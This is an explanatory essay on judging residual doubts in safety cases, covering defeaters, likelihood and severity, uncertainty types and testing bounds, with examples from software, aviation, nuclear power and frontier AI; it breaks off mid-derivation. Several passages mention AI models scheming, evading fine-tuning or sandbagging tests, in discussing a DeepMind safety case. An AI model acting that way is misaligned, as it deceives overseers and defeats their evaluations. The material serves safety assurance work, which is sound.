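# Judging the risk of residual doubts in a safety case

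## Safety cases and the doubts that remain in them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The people who build or operate a dangerous system write one so that others can check their reasoning. Safety cases are long established in the nuclear industry and in defence. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), in *Safety Case*, wants the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and to cover the particular use and surroundings that the system is meant for. AI developers and government institutes are now interested in safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

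Every finished safety case leaves some doubts, because tests cover only a sample of situations, reviewers miss things, and conditions can arise that nobody planned for. Someone then has to judge whether the risk from those doubts is small enough to accept.

### What a case contains and who decides on it

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and argument steps that connect them. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a small example from software. The claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging routines that programmers have switched off but left in. Engineers treat such code as hazardous because experience shows that a fault can make it reachable again, with unpredictable results. The evidence is the results of tests derived from the program's requirements, along with the tests' coverage, which is how much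 of the program's structure they exercised.

The test records support the claim that the tests achieved the specified coverage. A theory of testing then links coverage to reachability: if the tests exercised all of the code, none of it is unreachable. This inference holds only if the team measured coverage on the executable code that the machine runs, which can differ from the source code that people write, so the case includes this condition as a separate claim. In a full case, this fragment sits near the bottom of a tree of claims. The root, at the top, is the top-level claim about safety that the whole case exists to establish.

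Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes the usual division of labour in *nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). The dutyholder, the organisation responsible for the site, writes and owns the case, and ONR's inspectors assess it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), assessors review the case rather than rebuild it, and they may commission independent analyses and write a "sentencing statement" that records their own understanding of the system and their decision.

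In frontier AI the separation is weaker, since the developer writes the case and its own executives typically decide whether to deploy. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that the people who made it understood the system. They think it may no longer be, because developers are under time pressure and AI generates some of the documents.

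### What can become of a defeater

A defeater is a specific reason to think that a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step in the case may be wrong or insufficient. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, compare defeaters in an argument to hazards in a system. A defeater often starts as a vague unease ("I think there is something wrong here") that someone later turns into a specific objection. Until someone resolves the objection, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim, count as unsupported.

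Suppose a reviewer of the software example objects that the team measured coverage only on the source code. The team may be able to refute this with logs of measurements taken on the executable. The objection then no longer counts in the assessment, but it is worth keeping on file in case another reader raises it.

If the reviewer turns out to be right, the team has to change the argument or the system. It can repair the argument by repeating the measurement on the executable. If the new measurement reveals old debugging code, the team can repair the system by removing that code.

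The remaining possibility is to leave the defeater where it is. The team might conclude that source and executable differ so little in this program that the flaw is insignificant, record why, and move on. The defeater is now a residual doubt: its authors have neither removed nor fully mitigated it, and they know that it is there. (Bloomfield and Rushby lately prefer "residual concern", because in their probability calculations "doubt" already means one minus the probability that a claim is true.)

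### Indefeasible confidence and the debt it creates

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases, is unusually explicit about residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby compared it with other methods for quantifying confidence in a case and noted that none of the others provided for residual doubts in its arguments.

In Assurance 2.0, the subclaims in each step of the argument should entail the claim above them, so that the whole argument approximates a proof. In many older safety cases, the subclaims only make that claim plausible. Assessors using Assurance 2.0 ask whether the argument is valid, meaning its parts fit together logically, and whether it is sound, meaning the evidence and the individual steps also deserve belief.

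The standard for that belief is indefeasible confidence, which *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes as the condition that "no credible new information would change the judgement". This is demanding but falls short of certainty. Some doubts will always remain, as *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) explained when it first set out the method. A case stays indefeasible as long as its authors know about those doubts, have examined them, and have made a conscious decision about each. It loses that status if there may be doubts that nobody has noticed, or if the authors know of one and have not dealt with it.

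The difficulty is that once assessors have consciously accepted the residual doubts, they ignore them when judging whether the argument is sound. The supporting software does the same. When a user designates a defeater as a residual risk and justifies the designation, the program assigns it the value "false", as it does for a refuted objection. The program then treats the claims above it as being as well supported as if nobody had raised the doubt.

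In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it looks odd to gain confidence in the absence of faults by ignoring the doubts that could expose them. The practice relies on the assumption that the risk from these doubts is insignificant. Whoever makes that assumption must justify it by showing, for each doubt, that the likelihood of having wrongly treated it as residual, combined with the worst consequences that could follow, is below a threshold of concern. The doubts can be sorted into four named levels of risk, but there is no standard method for deciding what is acceptable.

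So the verdict "sound" depends on a risk assessment that is not part of the argument's logic. If that assessment is careless, rigour elsewhere in the case does not help much, because checking the logic will not reveal the flaw.

In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its frontier model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The company listed several defeaters to its own argument and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, took this to mean that the company had accepted the defeaters as residual risks. They found no quantification of those risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable, and concluded that nobody could accept them on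 that basis.

Two things weaken the criticism. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in a deployment decision or meant it as research. They also, with Bloomfield on the team, judged it by Assurance 2.0, a method it was not written to follow. But the missing explanation would matter under any method, because readers will want to know why a developer left an objection unresolved.

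### The kinds of doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish three kinds of residual doubt, and they get them by asking how a claim could be false in spite of the argument for it. Call the claim C. The argument for C either is deductive, so that the subclaims really entail what stands above them, or it is not. Splitting the probability that C is false along that line gives

P(not C) = P(not C | deductive) × P(deductive) + P(not C | not deductive) × P(not deductive).

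No probability exceeds 1, so setting P(deductive) and P(not C | not deductive) to 1 can only raise the total:

P(not C) ≤ P(not C | deductive) + P(not deductive).

The last term is the probability of the doubts about deductiveness. The other term divides further. A deductive argument could still be invalid, but software can check validity mechanically, and Bloomfield and Rushby assume that assessors have already rejected any invalid argument. If the argument is deductive, valid and sound, C is true and adds nothing to the sum. That leaves the chance that the argument is unsound, because something is wrong either with its evidence or with one of its interior steps, the ones that lead from claims to further claims. Hence

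P(not C) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts).

The bound uses deliberately pessimistic arithmetic, but it covers only the doubts that somebody has identified.

**Deductiveness doubts** concern a gap between the subclaims and the claim they support. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a system that can withstand two faults. Experience suggests this is enough for any expected mission, and the argument covers the cases of up to two faults. A third fault is still possible, so the subclaims do not strictly entail safety. The safety case could include an assumption that no third fault will occur, with a probability attached. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to leave an unresolved defeater on this step of the argument because it acknowledges the concern more openly.

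**Evidential doubts** are small, systematic doubts about the evidence. Assessors have normally weighed each item of evidence already, but they could overlook these doubts among the details. Static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it, is the standard example. The tool raises alarms that it cannot resolve, so people review them and dismiss the false ones, but reviewers make mistakes. The effect on any single claim may be too small to record, but the same weakness affects every claim that depends on such reviews, so it gets a separate entry.

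**Interior doubts** arise when the authors accept a reasoning step as deductive and valid but are unsure that it applies in its context. If the written justification is merely unconvincing, it would be best to write a better one, but Bloomfield and Rushby would accept the doubt as residual in some circumstances. They do not allow this when someone suspects that the step is wrong, because the subclaims may then fail to support the claim above them, and the consequences could be serious. Better evidence for the subclaims would not help, because the fault lies in what the authors infer from them. The authors need to investigate such a suspicion until it is gone.

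The first and last kinds of doubt are not entirely distinct, because in both the subclaims may fail to entail the claim. They seem to differ in that a third fault is a known gap whose frequency one can try to estimate, while there is no obvious limit to what a suspected error in the reasoning might undermine. But Bloomfield and Rushby also count an unspecific "something missing here" as a deductiveness doubt, and that is hardly easier to bound than a suspected error. An author who wanted to keep an awkward doubt in the case would therefore have some room to choose the more convenient label.

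*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposed a fourth kind of doubt for frontier AI, **contextual doubt**, which arises from external factors that the developer cannot control but that significantly affect safety. Barrett, Fox and colleagues worked on a case about cyber misuse, and one uncertainty they listed for such a case is a sophisticated attacker who uses undisclosed AI tools. This seems to fit the new category well, because the developer can test its own model thoroughly and still not know what others will combine it with.

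They offered the category as a conjecture from a preliminary analysis, and it overlaps with the original three. A third fault can also come from the environment. Bloomfield and Rushby sort doubts by which part of the argument they affect, while the term "contextual doubt" describes where a doubt comes from, so one doubt can belong to both schemes. The practical reason to use the label is that it prompts safety case writers to look outside the system, where much of the uncertainty about a general-purpose model lies.

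### Uncertainty, confidence and risk

Doubts also differ in what the uncertainty is about. Bloomfield and Rushby use the standard terms. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty in the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the world, such as whether the evidence for some property is conclusive. More money and effort can reduce both, but neither ever reaches zero. The kinds of doubt described above can involve either type. For example, the doubt about a possible third fault is mainly aleatoric, while the fallible review of alarms leaves an epistemic doubt about whether the code contains a bug.

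Confusing the two can be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had serious concerns about how the O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets, would behave in the cold, but could express them only qualitatively. Managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

People also easily confuse confidence in a claim with the risk of harm when the claim is itself about risk. The top-level claim in the cyber misuse case is that deploying the AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Confidence is also a probability, but it measures how strongly someone believes the claim is true.

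Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to separate a claim from the confidence in it. A forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny all day, and records show that one in twenty such forecasts has been wrong. If past performance is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can say with 95% confidence that tomorrow will be sunny. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting rather than the weather, and it would still do so if the forecast were itself a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun.

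The comparison is too favourable to safety cases in one respect, because forecasters have a long record of correct and incorrect forecasts. People who write a safety case for a new kind of system have no comparable record, so their confidence figure has to be a subjective judgement.

A stronger claim can also be harder to support with confidence. A developer that claims its system poses no cyber risk would probably struggle to find an argument that deserves much confidence. If it instead claims that the probability of harm above a stated number of dollars or deaths is at most some percentage, it promises less, but its argument may be much more trustworthy.

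The probability that a residual doubt is justified is not enough to determine its risk. Suppose the assessors in the software example are 95% confident that the program has no unreachable code. They can't calculate the expected harm from the other 5% alone, because harm would occur only if the code existed, a fault made it reachable while the system was in use, and running it hurt someone.

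## Stating the risk and checking whether it can be assessed

Nobody can estimate the risk from a doubt such as "the testing may not have been good enough", because it doesn't specify what could go wrong, how often, or who would be harmed. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), a background document from the European Food Safety Authority, describes the uncertainty of an ill-defined question as unquantifiable. Assessors therefore have to rewrite the doubt as a question about harm before they can check whether anyone could answer it.

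### From doubt to harm

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, names the steps in between. A fault is a flaw in the system or in the thinking behind it, such as code that departs from its specification or a wrong assumption about the system's surroundings. A faulty system fails only if it encounters the fault while operating, this puts it into an incorrect state (an error), and the error leads it to violate one of its requirements (a failure). Fault-tolerant systems detect and correct errors before they lead to failure. A failure may cause harm, for example by injuring someone or destroying property.

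Bloomfield and Rushby would ideally have assessors follow each residual doubt along this path. Assessors would consider the faults that the doubt might lead to, the failures those faults might cause, how often they would occur and how bad the outcomes would be, all in the worst case. Take the doubt about unreachable code, and suppose that the program controls an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein. The chain might read:

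1. Doubt: the team measured test coverage on the source code, which may differ from the executable.
2. Fault: the executable contains an old debugging routine.
3. Error: another fault makes the routine reachable, and it overwrites the dose setting.
4. Failure: the pump delivers the drug too fast.
5. Harm: the patient dies or suffers an injury.

The assessors then have to estimate something like how many patients leftover debugging code will kill or injure if 2,000 pumps run this program for ten years. That may still be hard, but the chain shows where evidence would help. Measuring coverage on the executable would show whether the routine is there. A separate device that cuts off an excessive flow would protect the patient even if the routine is there.

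Many published doubts are far less specific than this. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Defeater Cards* that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work." They propose a standard form for recording a defeater, with fields for what it challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how to deal with it.

One of their worked cards concerns a small drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight. It detects other aircraft by combining radar, optical sensors and the position signals that aircraft broadcast. In glare or partial cloud the sensors can disagree, and the drone switches back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. According to the card, this happened in 15 of 100 test missions, and in two of eight test flights the drone took evasive action too late.

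The card covers most of the chain, including a frequency, but leaves out the last step. Late evasive action does harm only if another aircraft is on a collision course, and the card has no figure for how often that happens or how much harm a collision would do. So the 15% is not the likelihood of harm.

The chain fits the misuse of an AI model less well, because the model may do what its user wants. Rushby's definitions can cover this case, since a wrong assumption about the world counts as a fault and systems have requirements about harm as well as usefulness. But misuse can count as a failure only if someone has written down what the model must not do.

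### Exposure and the unit of harm

A likelihood needs to be stated for a given period or amount of use. Rushby cites the American rules for commercial aircraft. Under these rules, a catastrophic failure, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The accompanying guidance suggests a probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour as an aid to judgement.

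How large a risk looks can depend on the exposure it is measured over. By 2017 the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights. A failure that occurs once in a million flights might seem remote to a passenger, but it would have happened about 62 times across that fleet. Similarly, an AI model that answers millions of requests a day would fail several times a day if it failed once in a million requests. An assessor who writes "one in a million" therefore needs to say whether this is per request, per user or per year.

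Severity also needs a unit. Aviation has categories from "catastrophic" down to "no effect", each with a description. Rushby doubts that anyone can quantify severity in general, because there are so many kinds of harm, but it should be possible to rank the harms that a given system's failures could cause.

Frontier AI has no agreed scale for the severity of harm. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not define the "severe harm" that it ruled out. In another publication, the company described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* rejects this, arguing that while society has no consensus, the developer must state what scale of harm its case covers, because nobody can review a claim about an undefined property.

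The reviewers therefore adopted a working definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties, from a single incident. They drew on New York's RAISE Act, a law about frontier AI developers, and a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. They cite the Act as setting its threshold at death or severe injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property damage. On the British scale, "severe" covers 101 to 1,000 deaths.

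The upper limit of 1,000 deaths makes sense for one level on a scale, but as a definition of severe harm it would exclude anything worse. An appendix to the review uses the more sensible wording "greater than 100 fatalities".

A fixed unit also lets readers check how people use it. The reviewers cite two software accidents to show that severe harm can follow from a single change under ordinary oversight. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm over $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike accident meets the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, though their argument still holds with that one example.

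The words "from a single incident" suit a doubt about sabotage, where one event could do all the damage. But an AI model that gives slightly bad medical advice to millions of people could kill more than 100 of them without any single incident meeting the definition. An assessor with a doubt about this kind of harm would need a different unit, such as deaths per year.

### Three probabilities that people call likelihood

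"Likelihood" can mean the probability that the defeater is true, the probability that harm follows if it is true, or the probability that the assessors were wrong to class the doubt as residual. Invented figures for the infusion pump show how much these probabilities can differ.

Suppose that the assessors think there is a 5% chance that the debugging routine is in the executable. If it is, they put the chance that it kills someone within ten years at 1%. The overall probability of a death is then

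0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000. Their threshold of concern is 1 in 1,000, so they accept the doubt as residual. But they are unsure about the 1%. They think there is a 20% chance that the right figure is above 2%, which would put the overall probability above the threshold. So there is a 20% chance that they have misclassified the doubt.

An assessor could call the 5%, the 1% or the 20% "the likelihood" and multiply the wrong one by the severity. Using the 20% as the probability of a death, for example, would make the estimated risk 400 times too high.

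For the cyber misuse case, Barrett and colleagues used a panel of language-model instances in place of human experts to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters is true. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The defeater that models scheme and evade fine-tuning got 19%. The researchers wanted the estimates partly to help a team decide which defeaters to investigate first, and the probability that a defeater is true is relevant to that decision. But the estimates do not rank the defeaters by risk. Scheming has the lowest probability, yet a scheming model might do far more damage than, say, evaluators who choose biased test tasks under pressure, a defeater that got 66%.

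When discussing residual risk, Barrett and colleagues use "likelihood" differently, to mean how often an attack would occur and go undetected for more than a day.

Rushby keeps the probability that a system is faulty apart from the probability that it fails if it is faulty. A system without faults cannot fail, on Rushby's definitions, so the probability that it fails when someone calls on it is

P(fails) = P(fails | faulty) × P(faulty).

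Early regulators of nuclear protection systems seem to have assumed that the system was faulty, which sets P(faulty) to 1. They used extensive random testing to show that it would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If they had accepted 90% confidence that it had no faults, they could have reached the same result with much less testing, by showing a failure rate of one in 100, since 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Rushby warns that this simplifies the full treatment. The aircraft guidance appears to make the opposite assumption, that a faulty system will certainly fail, so the case depends entirely on showing that there are no faults. Taken literally, this would require 99.9999999% confidence that there are none, which Rushby calls completely implausible.

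Bloomfield and Rushby have used all three meanings. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* defines the risk from a possible fault as the likelihood of activating it multiplied by the cost of the resulting failure, so this likelihood assumes that the fault exists. The paper's conclusion refers instead to the likelihood that the doubts "may be falsified", which seems to concern whether they matter at all. Their 2025 report on quantifying confidence bases its requirement for residual doubts on the likelihood of having misclassified them. A page later, it uses "the likelihood of harm" for assessors who want to attach a number to the concern.

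These differences are probably not deliberate. The requirement about misclassification is still useful, because it draws attention to errors by the assessors, which the other two probabilities leave out. But Bloomfield and Rushby do not explain how to combine the probability of misclassification with the consequences. Multiplying them would be very pessimistic, since even a misclassified doubt usually causes no harm.

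"Severity" has a similar problem, because on a defeater card it measures how badly the defeater damages the argument, not the size of the harm. A defeater may destroy the argument for a claim that happens to be true, in which case no harm results. The severity scale runs from a minor gap in the reasoning to a critical failure, and "likelihood" separates theoretical concerns from probable weaknesses. Gohar and colleagues have good reasons to record this, since an auditor wants to know which objections threaten the case.

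Their own drone card does not follow the definition. They rate the severity as moderate to high because evasive manoeuvres came too late, which is a fact about the drone rather than the argument. Anyone who uses a severity rating from such a card in a risk calculation should first check whether it describes the system or the argument.

### Which doubts can be assessed

Bloomfield and Rushby consider it feasible to work out the frequency and worst outcome of some doubts, such as how many sensors might fail during a mission. For others, they write, "it seems less so". Their example is the human review of static-analysis alarms. Statistics on how often reviewers make mistakes might put a bound on the frequency of failure, but the consequences "seem very hard to ascertain".

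Barrett and colleagues take this to mean that risk assessment may be possible for some doubts but not all. The original claim is a little weaker, that one kind of doubt is harder to assess, not that it is impossible to assess. Neither team gives a test for telling the two kinds apart, but comparing the sensors with the alarms suggests six conditions that make assessment easier.

One condition for assessing the risk is that somebody can name the hazard. This is easy with the sensors, where the hazard is that more of them fail than the design tolerates. A dismissed alarm points to a place in the code and a type of bug, but the reviewer thought there was no bug and so had no reason to work out what a bug there would do. Still, testers can measure how often a system fails without naming every cause. The random tests of nuclear protection systems counted failures from any fault, including faults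 nobody had thought of. This works if the tests resemble real demands and all the failures have much the same consequence. A program with many functions can fail in many ways, so a total count of its failures would be little help in judging harm.

The next condition is that relevant past cases exist. Sensors have a service history, and an organisation could record its reviewers' mistakes by giving them alarms whose answers it already knows. When past cases are scarce, people turn to models. Andy Stirling's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* compares such models with the record for nuclear reactors. Regulators used models to estimate that large releases of radioactivity would occur less than once per million reactor-years. After Chernobyl and the three meltdowns at Fukushima, Stirling puts the observed rate at more than one per 4,000 reactor-years, at least 250 times higher.

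The three reactors at Fukushima failed in a single disaster, so they could be counted as one accident. That would reduce the total from four to two and halve the rate, which would still be more than 100 times the calculated figure. A more serious objection is that a record covering many designs is a poor guide to any particular one. This objection applies to all historical data, because someone always has to argue that the past cases are similar enough.

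That argument is easier if the environment is stable. Rushby thinks assurance requires predictability in both the system and its surroundings, and suspects that newer systems may lack both. The drone was tested in the Arizona desert, and the card lists an assumption that sensor noise behaves the same way in every environment. If that is wrong, the figure of 15% may not hold over a foggy coast. However, the environment only has to be stable for the period the prediction covers. Rushby suggests that when regulators certify a new aircraft, they initially need confidence only in the first six months or so of operation with a small fleet. They can renew the prediction as experience accumulates.

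Past data is a less reliable guide to risk when there is an adversary because an attacker, unlike a faulty sensor, looks for whatever the defenders are not watching. Barrett and colleagues point out that attackers explicitly try to avoid detection by monitoring. Some adversarial risks can still be estimated. Insurers can price burglary even though burglars adapt, presumably because burglars' methods change slowly compared with the rate at which claims come in. With a frontier model, new methods of attack may appear before anyone has data on the old ones. The model itself could also be the adversary. The reviewers of the Gemini case objected that it contained no proof against sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly in tests.

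It also helps if the consequences are bounded. The loss of an aircraft is terrible, but the number of people on board is known. The static-analysis example is harder because a bug behind a dismissed alarm could do nothing or could disable a critical function. Since risk is the product of likelihood and severity, a good limit on the likelihood is of little use without any limit on the severity. But if the worst outcome is trivial, as with a tool's complaints about programming style, the frequency hardly matters.

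Sometimes the consequences seem unbounded only because nobody has described the system. Google DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant only within the AI company or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The developer could clarify this in one sentence, and if the answer were the AI company alone, the range of possible harm would be much smaller.

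The last condition is that people would notice the failures. Airlines report incidents promptly and investigators look into them, so a year without sensor failures is evidence that sensors rarely fail. If a bug occasionally corrupts data, people may never trace the corruption to the alarm that a reviewer dismissed. Experts were slow to recognise that a group of industrial chemicals was damaging the ozone layer, because the chemicals had seemed inert and harmless. Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, points out that the early warnings came from dissenters, before anyone had formally described the chemicals as a possible risk.

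A doubt can fail to meet some of these conditions and still be assessable. Careful testing can make up for an unnamed hazard, and frequent updates can make up for a changing environment. Unbounded consequences and unnoticed failures are harder to deal with because more data of the same kind does not help. When failures go unnoticed, the records look the same as those of a safe system.

### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

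For a century, economists have distinguished uncertainty that can be measured from uncertainty that cannot. In a 1921 book, Frank Knight called the first kind "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the second. Stirling, who researches how governments use scientific advice, builds on this distinction. Calculating a risk requires knowing what could happen and how probable it is, and either kind of knowledge can be adequate or inadequate, which gives four conditions. Stirling calls only one of them "uncertainty", so the word is much narrower here than in the terms "aleatoric uncertainty" and "epistemic uncertainty".

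Stirling's scheme was not designed for safety cases, but it is possible to find a residual doubt for each cell:

| | Clear what could happen | Unclear or disputed what could happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-founded probabilities** | **Risk.** More sensors may fail during a mission than the design tolerates. | **Ambiguity.** The safety case for an AI model counts only the money lost to common online fraud, and assessors disagree about whether to include victims' distress. |
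| **Poorly founded probabilities** | **Uncertainty.** Executives may ignore the shutdown protocol when they are under pressure to keep an AI system online. | **Ignorance.** A reviewer suspects that the argument omits a way for the system to fail, but cannot say what it is. |

The doubt about executives is adapted from Barrett and colleagues' cyber misuse case. The possible outcome is clear (the system would stay online past the deadline), but there is hardly any record of what executives do in that position. The doubt about fraud also comes from that case, where they remark that it considered only monetary harms. More data on fraud would not settle this doubt, because the assessors disagree about what to count.

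Stirling accepts that ordinary risk methods work for some things, such as consumer products in normal use, airline-safety statistics and familiar diseases, though surprises can undermine a calculation even there. For the other three conditions, Stirling wants experts to present several reasonable interpretations, each with its assumptions, rather than negotiate a single answer.

For the definition of severe harm, this would mean reporting how the conclusion changes if the threshold is 50 deaths or 100, or if harm is measured in money or injuries. The external reviewers had to choose one definition to do their work, which was reasonable. But their choice settled a disagreement about values without adding any information about the model.

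Not every doubt fits the scheme. Statistics might bound the frequency of the doubt about static-analysis alarms, but its consequences are hard to know. The table's headings place it under ambiguity, yet nobody disagrees about what would count as harm. People do not know which harm would occur. It seems better to use the scheme to ask what kind of knowledge is missing than to sort doubts into categories.

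A doubt can also change from one kind to another. A reviewer who suspects that something is missing may realise that the tests never covered glare, and so identify a specific hazard. Test flights might then turn the doubt into an ordinary risk. The reverse happens when a developer moves a well-tested system to a new setting, where the old failure rates may no longer apply.

### Whether a number is always available

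Anyone who thinks of probabilities as degrees of belief may find all this unnecessary. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* (2017) summarises Dominic Roser's argument that the distinction between risk and uncertainty is irrelevant in practice. Roser argues that policy-makers almost always have subjective probabilities and should base decisions on the best available ones, even if those have little support.

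There are good reasons to state the risk as a number. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves define confidence as subjective probability, and they let assessors attach a number to any residual concern. An assessor who refuses to give one still has to accept or reject the system, and accepting it makes sense only if they think the risk is low enough. Verbal descriptions of risk can also hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that during the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to a major strategic failure.

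But a safety case has to convince people other than the person who supplied the number. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, assessors may be unable to make any quantitative judgement about an uncertainty even when the question is well defined, most likely when the problem is novel or complex. Roser could reply that assessors would give a number if pressed, and they probably would, but others would have little reason to accept it.

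Stirling's best evidence for this comes from energy policy, which has one of the most mature traditions of quantitative risk comparison. Stirling looked at 63 studies of the economic costs that different energy technologies impose by damaging health and the environment. Many of the studies gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, yet results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study would have had a precise number without knowing that equally respectable experts had reached a very different one.

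Subjective probabilities may still be useful despite this reply, and Knight may have thought so too. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* (2020) reports that Knight expected people to assess uncertainty through subjective estimates, while risk could be measured objectively. On that reading, risk differs from uncertainty in how well founded the probability is. Roser thinks people should follow precautionary intuitions even when they have probabilities. The two sides therefore agree that a poorly supported probability may be all there is, and that having it does not remove the need for caution.

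Bloomfield and Rushby do not think that assessors need an exact figure for the risk of a residual doubt, as long as they know that it is well below the threshold of concern. Estimates from competent people could differ by a factor of 100 and still be good enough if the highest is below the threshold. If some are above it and some below, averaging them would not justify accepting the doubt, because the decision would depend on whom the developer had asked.

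## Estimating likelihood and severity from data

The doubt about failing sensors is among the easiest to estimate from data. Suppose a system has six sensors and works as long as no more than two fail, so the residual doubt is about a third failure. Suppose also that, based on service history, each sensor has a 0.001 probability of failing during a mission. All numbers in the sensor example are illustrative.

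### Six sensors and a shared cause

If the sensors fail independently, the probability that three particular sensors fail and the other three survive is 0.001³ × 0.999³. There are 20 ways to choose three sensors out of six, so the probability of exactly three failures is

20 × 0.001³ × 0.999³ ≈ 0.00000002,

or 2 in 100 million. The chance of four or more failures adds less than a thousandth to this.

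Now suppose that 1% of sensor failures have a shared cause that disables all six sensors at once, such as icing or a maintenance error repeated on every sensor. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Its probability is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, which is 500 times the earlier figure, and adding sensors would not reduce it. With eight sensors, of which any four could fail safely, the probability of too many independent failures would drop to about 6 in 100 trillion, but a shared cause would still disable all eight once in 100,000 missions.

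The estimate therefore depends far more on the assumption of independence than on a sensor's failure rate. If the true rate were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the figure calculated by assuming independence would rise by a factor of about 8, which is small compared with 500.

The service history gives much better evidence of the failure rate than of the shared cause. Over 10,000 missions, an assessor would expect about 60 sensor failures, enough to estimate the 0.001 failure rate fairly well. But there is a 90% chance that the shared cause would not have occurred in those missions. In that case, the assessor would see about 60 isolated failures and might reasonably conclude that sensors fail independently.

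Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, described the same problem in software. In their example, three teams each write a version of a program, and the system takes the majority output, so it fails only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. Each version is wrong once in a million executions. If their errors are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the probability of failure over an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli call this calculation "meaningless" without independence, because the hourly probability could then be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

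Experiments suggest that different versions of a program don't fail independently. Knight and Leveson commissioned 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so even teams that never spoke to each other would tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Having several versions did improve reliability in such experiments, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would predict.

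Independence is easier to defend for hardware. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable for components that have separate housings and power supplies and are electrically isolated and shielded from the environment. An assessor could go through what the six sensors share (power, weather, manufacturer, maintenance crew, software) and argue about each item. If nobody can defend a figure as low as 1% for the shared causes, it would be prudent to try a higher one. At 10%, the probability of losing all six sensors is 1 in 10,000, and the doubt may no longer be below the threshold of concern.

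### What failure-free testing can show

Sometimes the only data is a series of tests in which nothing went wrong. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n trials without failing. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is 1 in 1,000. A system worse than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

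The bound falls slowly, since each tenfold improvement takes ten times as many trials. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is below that of human drivers, about one per 100 million miles. (The rule gives 300 million miles for a rate of exactly one per 100 million.)

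The target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight is far harder to demonstrate. By the same rule, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini point out that meeting the target would still leave about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has several systems that could fail this badly, so the target isn't absurd.

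Littlewood and Strigini reached their own conclusion through Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an assessor who starts with no useful belief, the probability that a system survives a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

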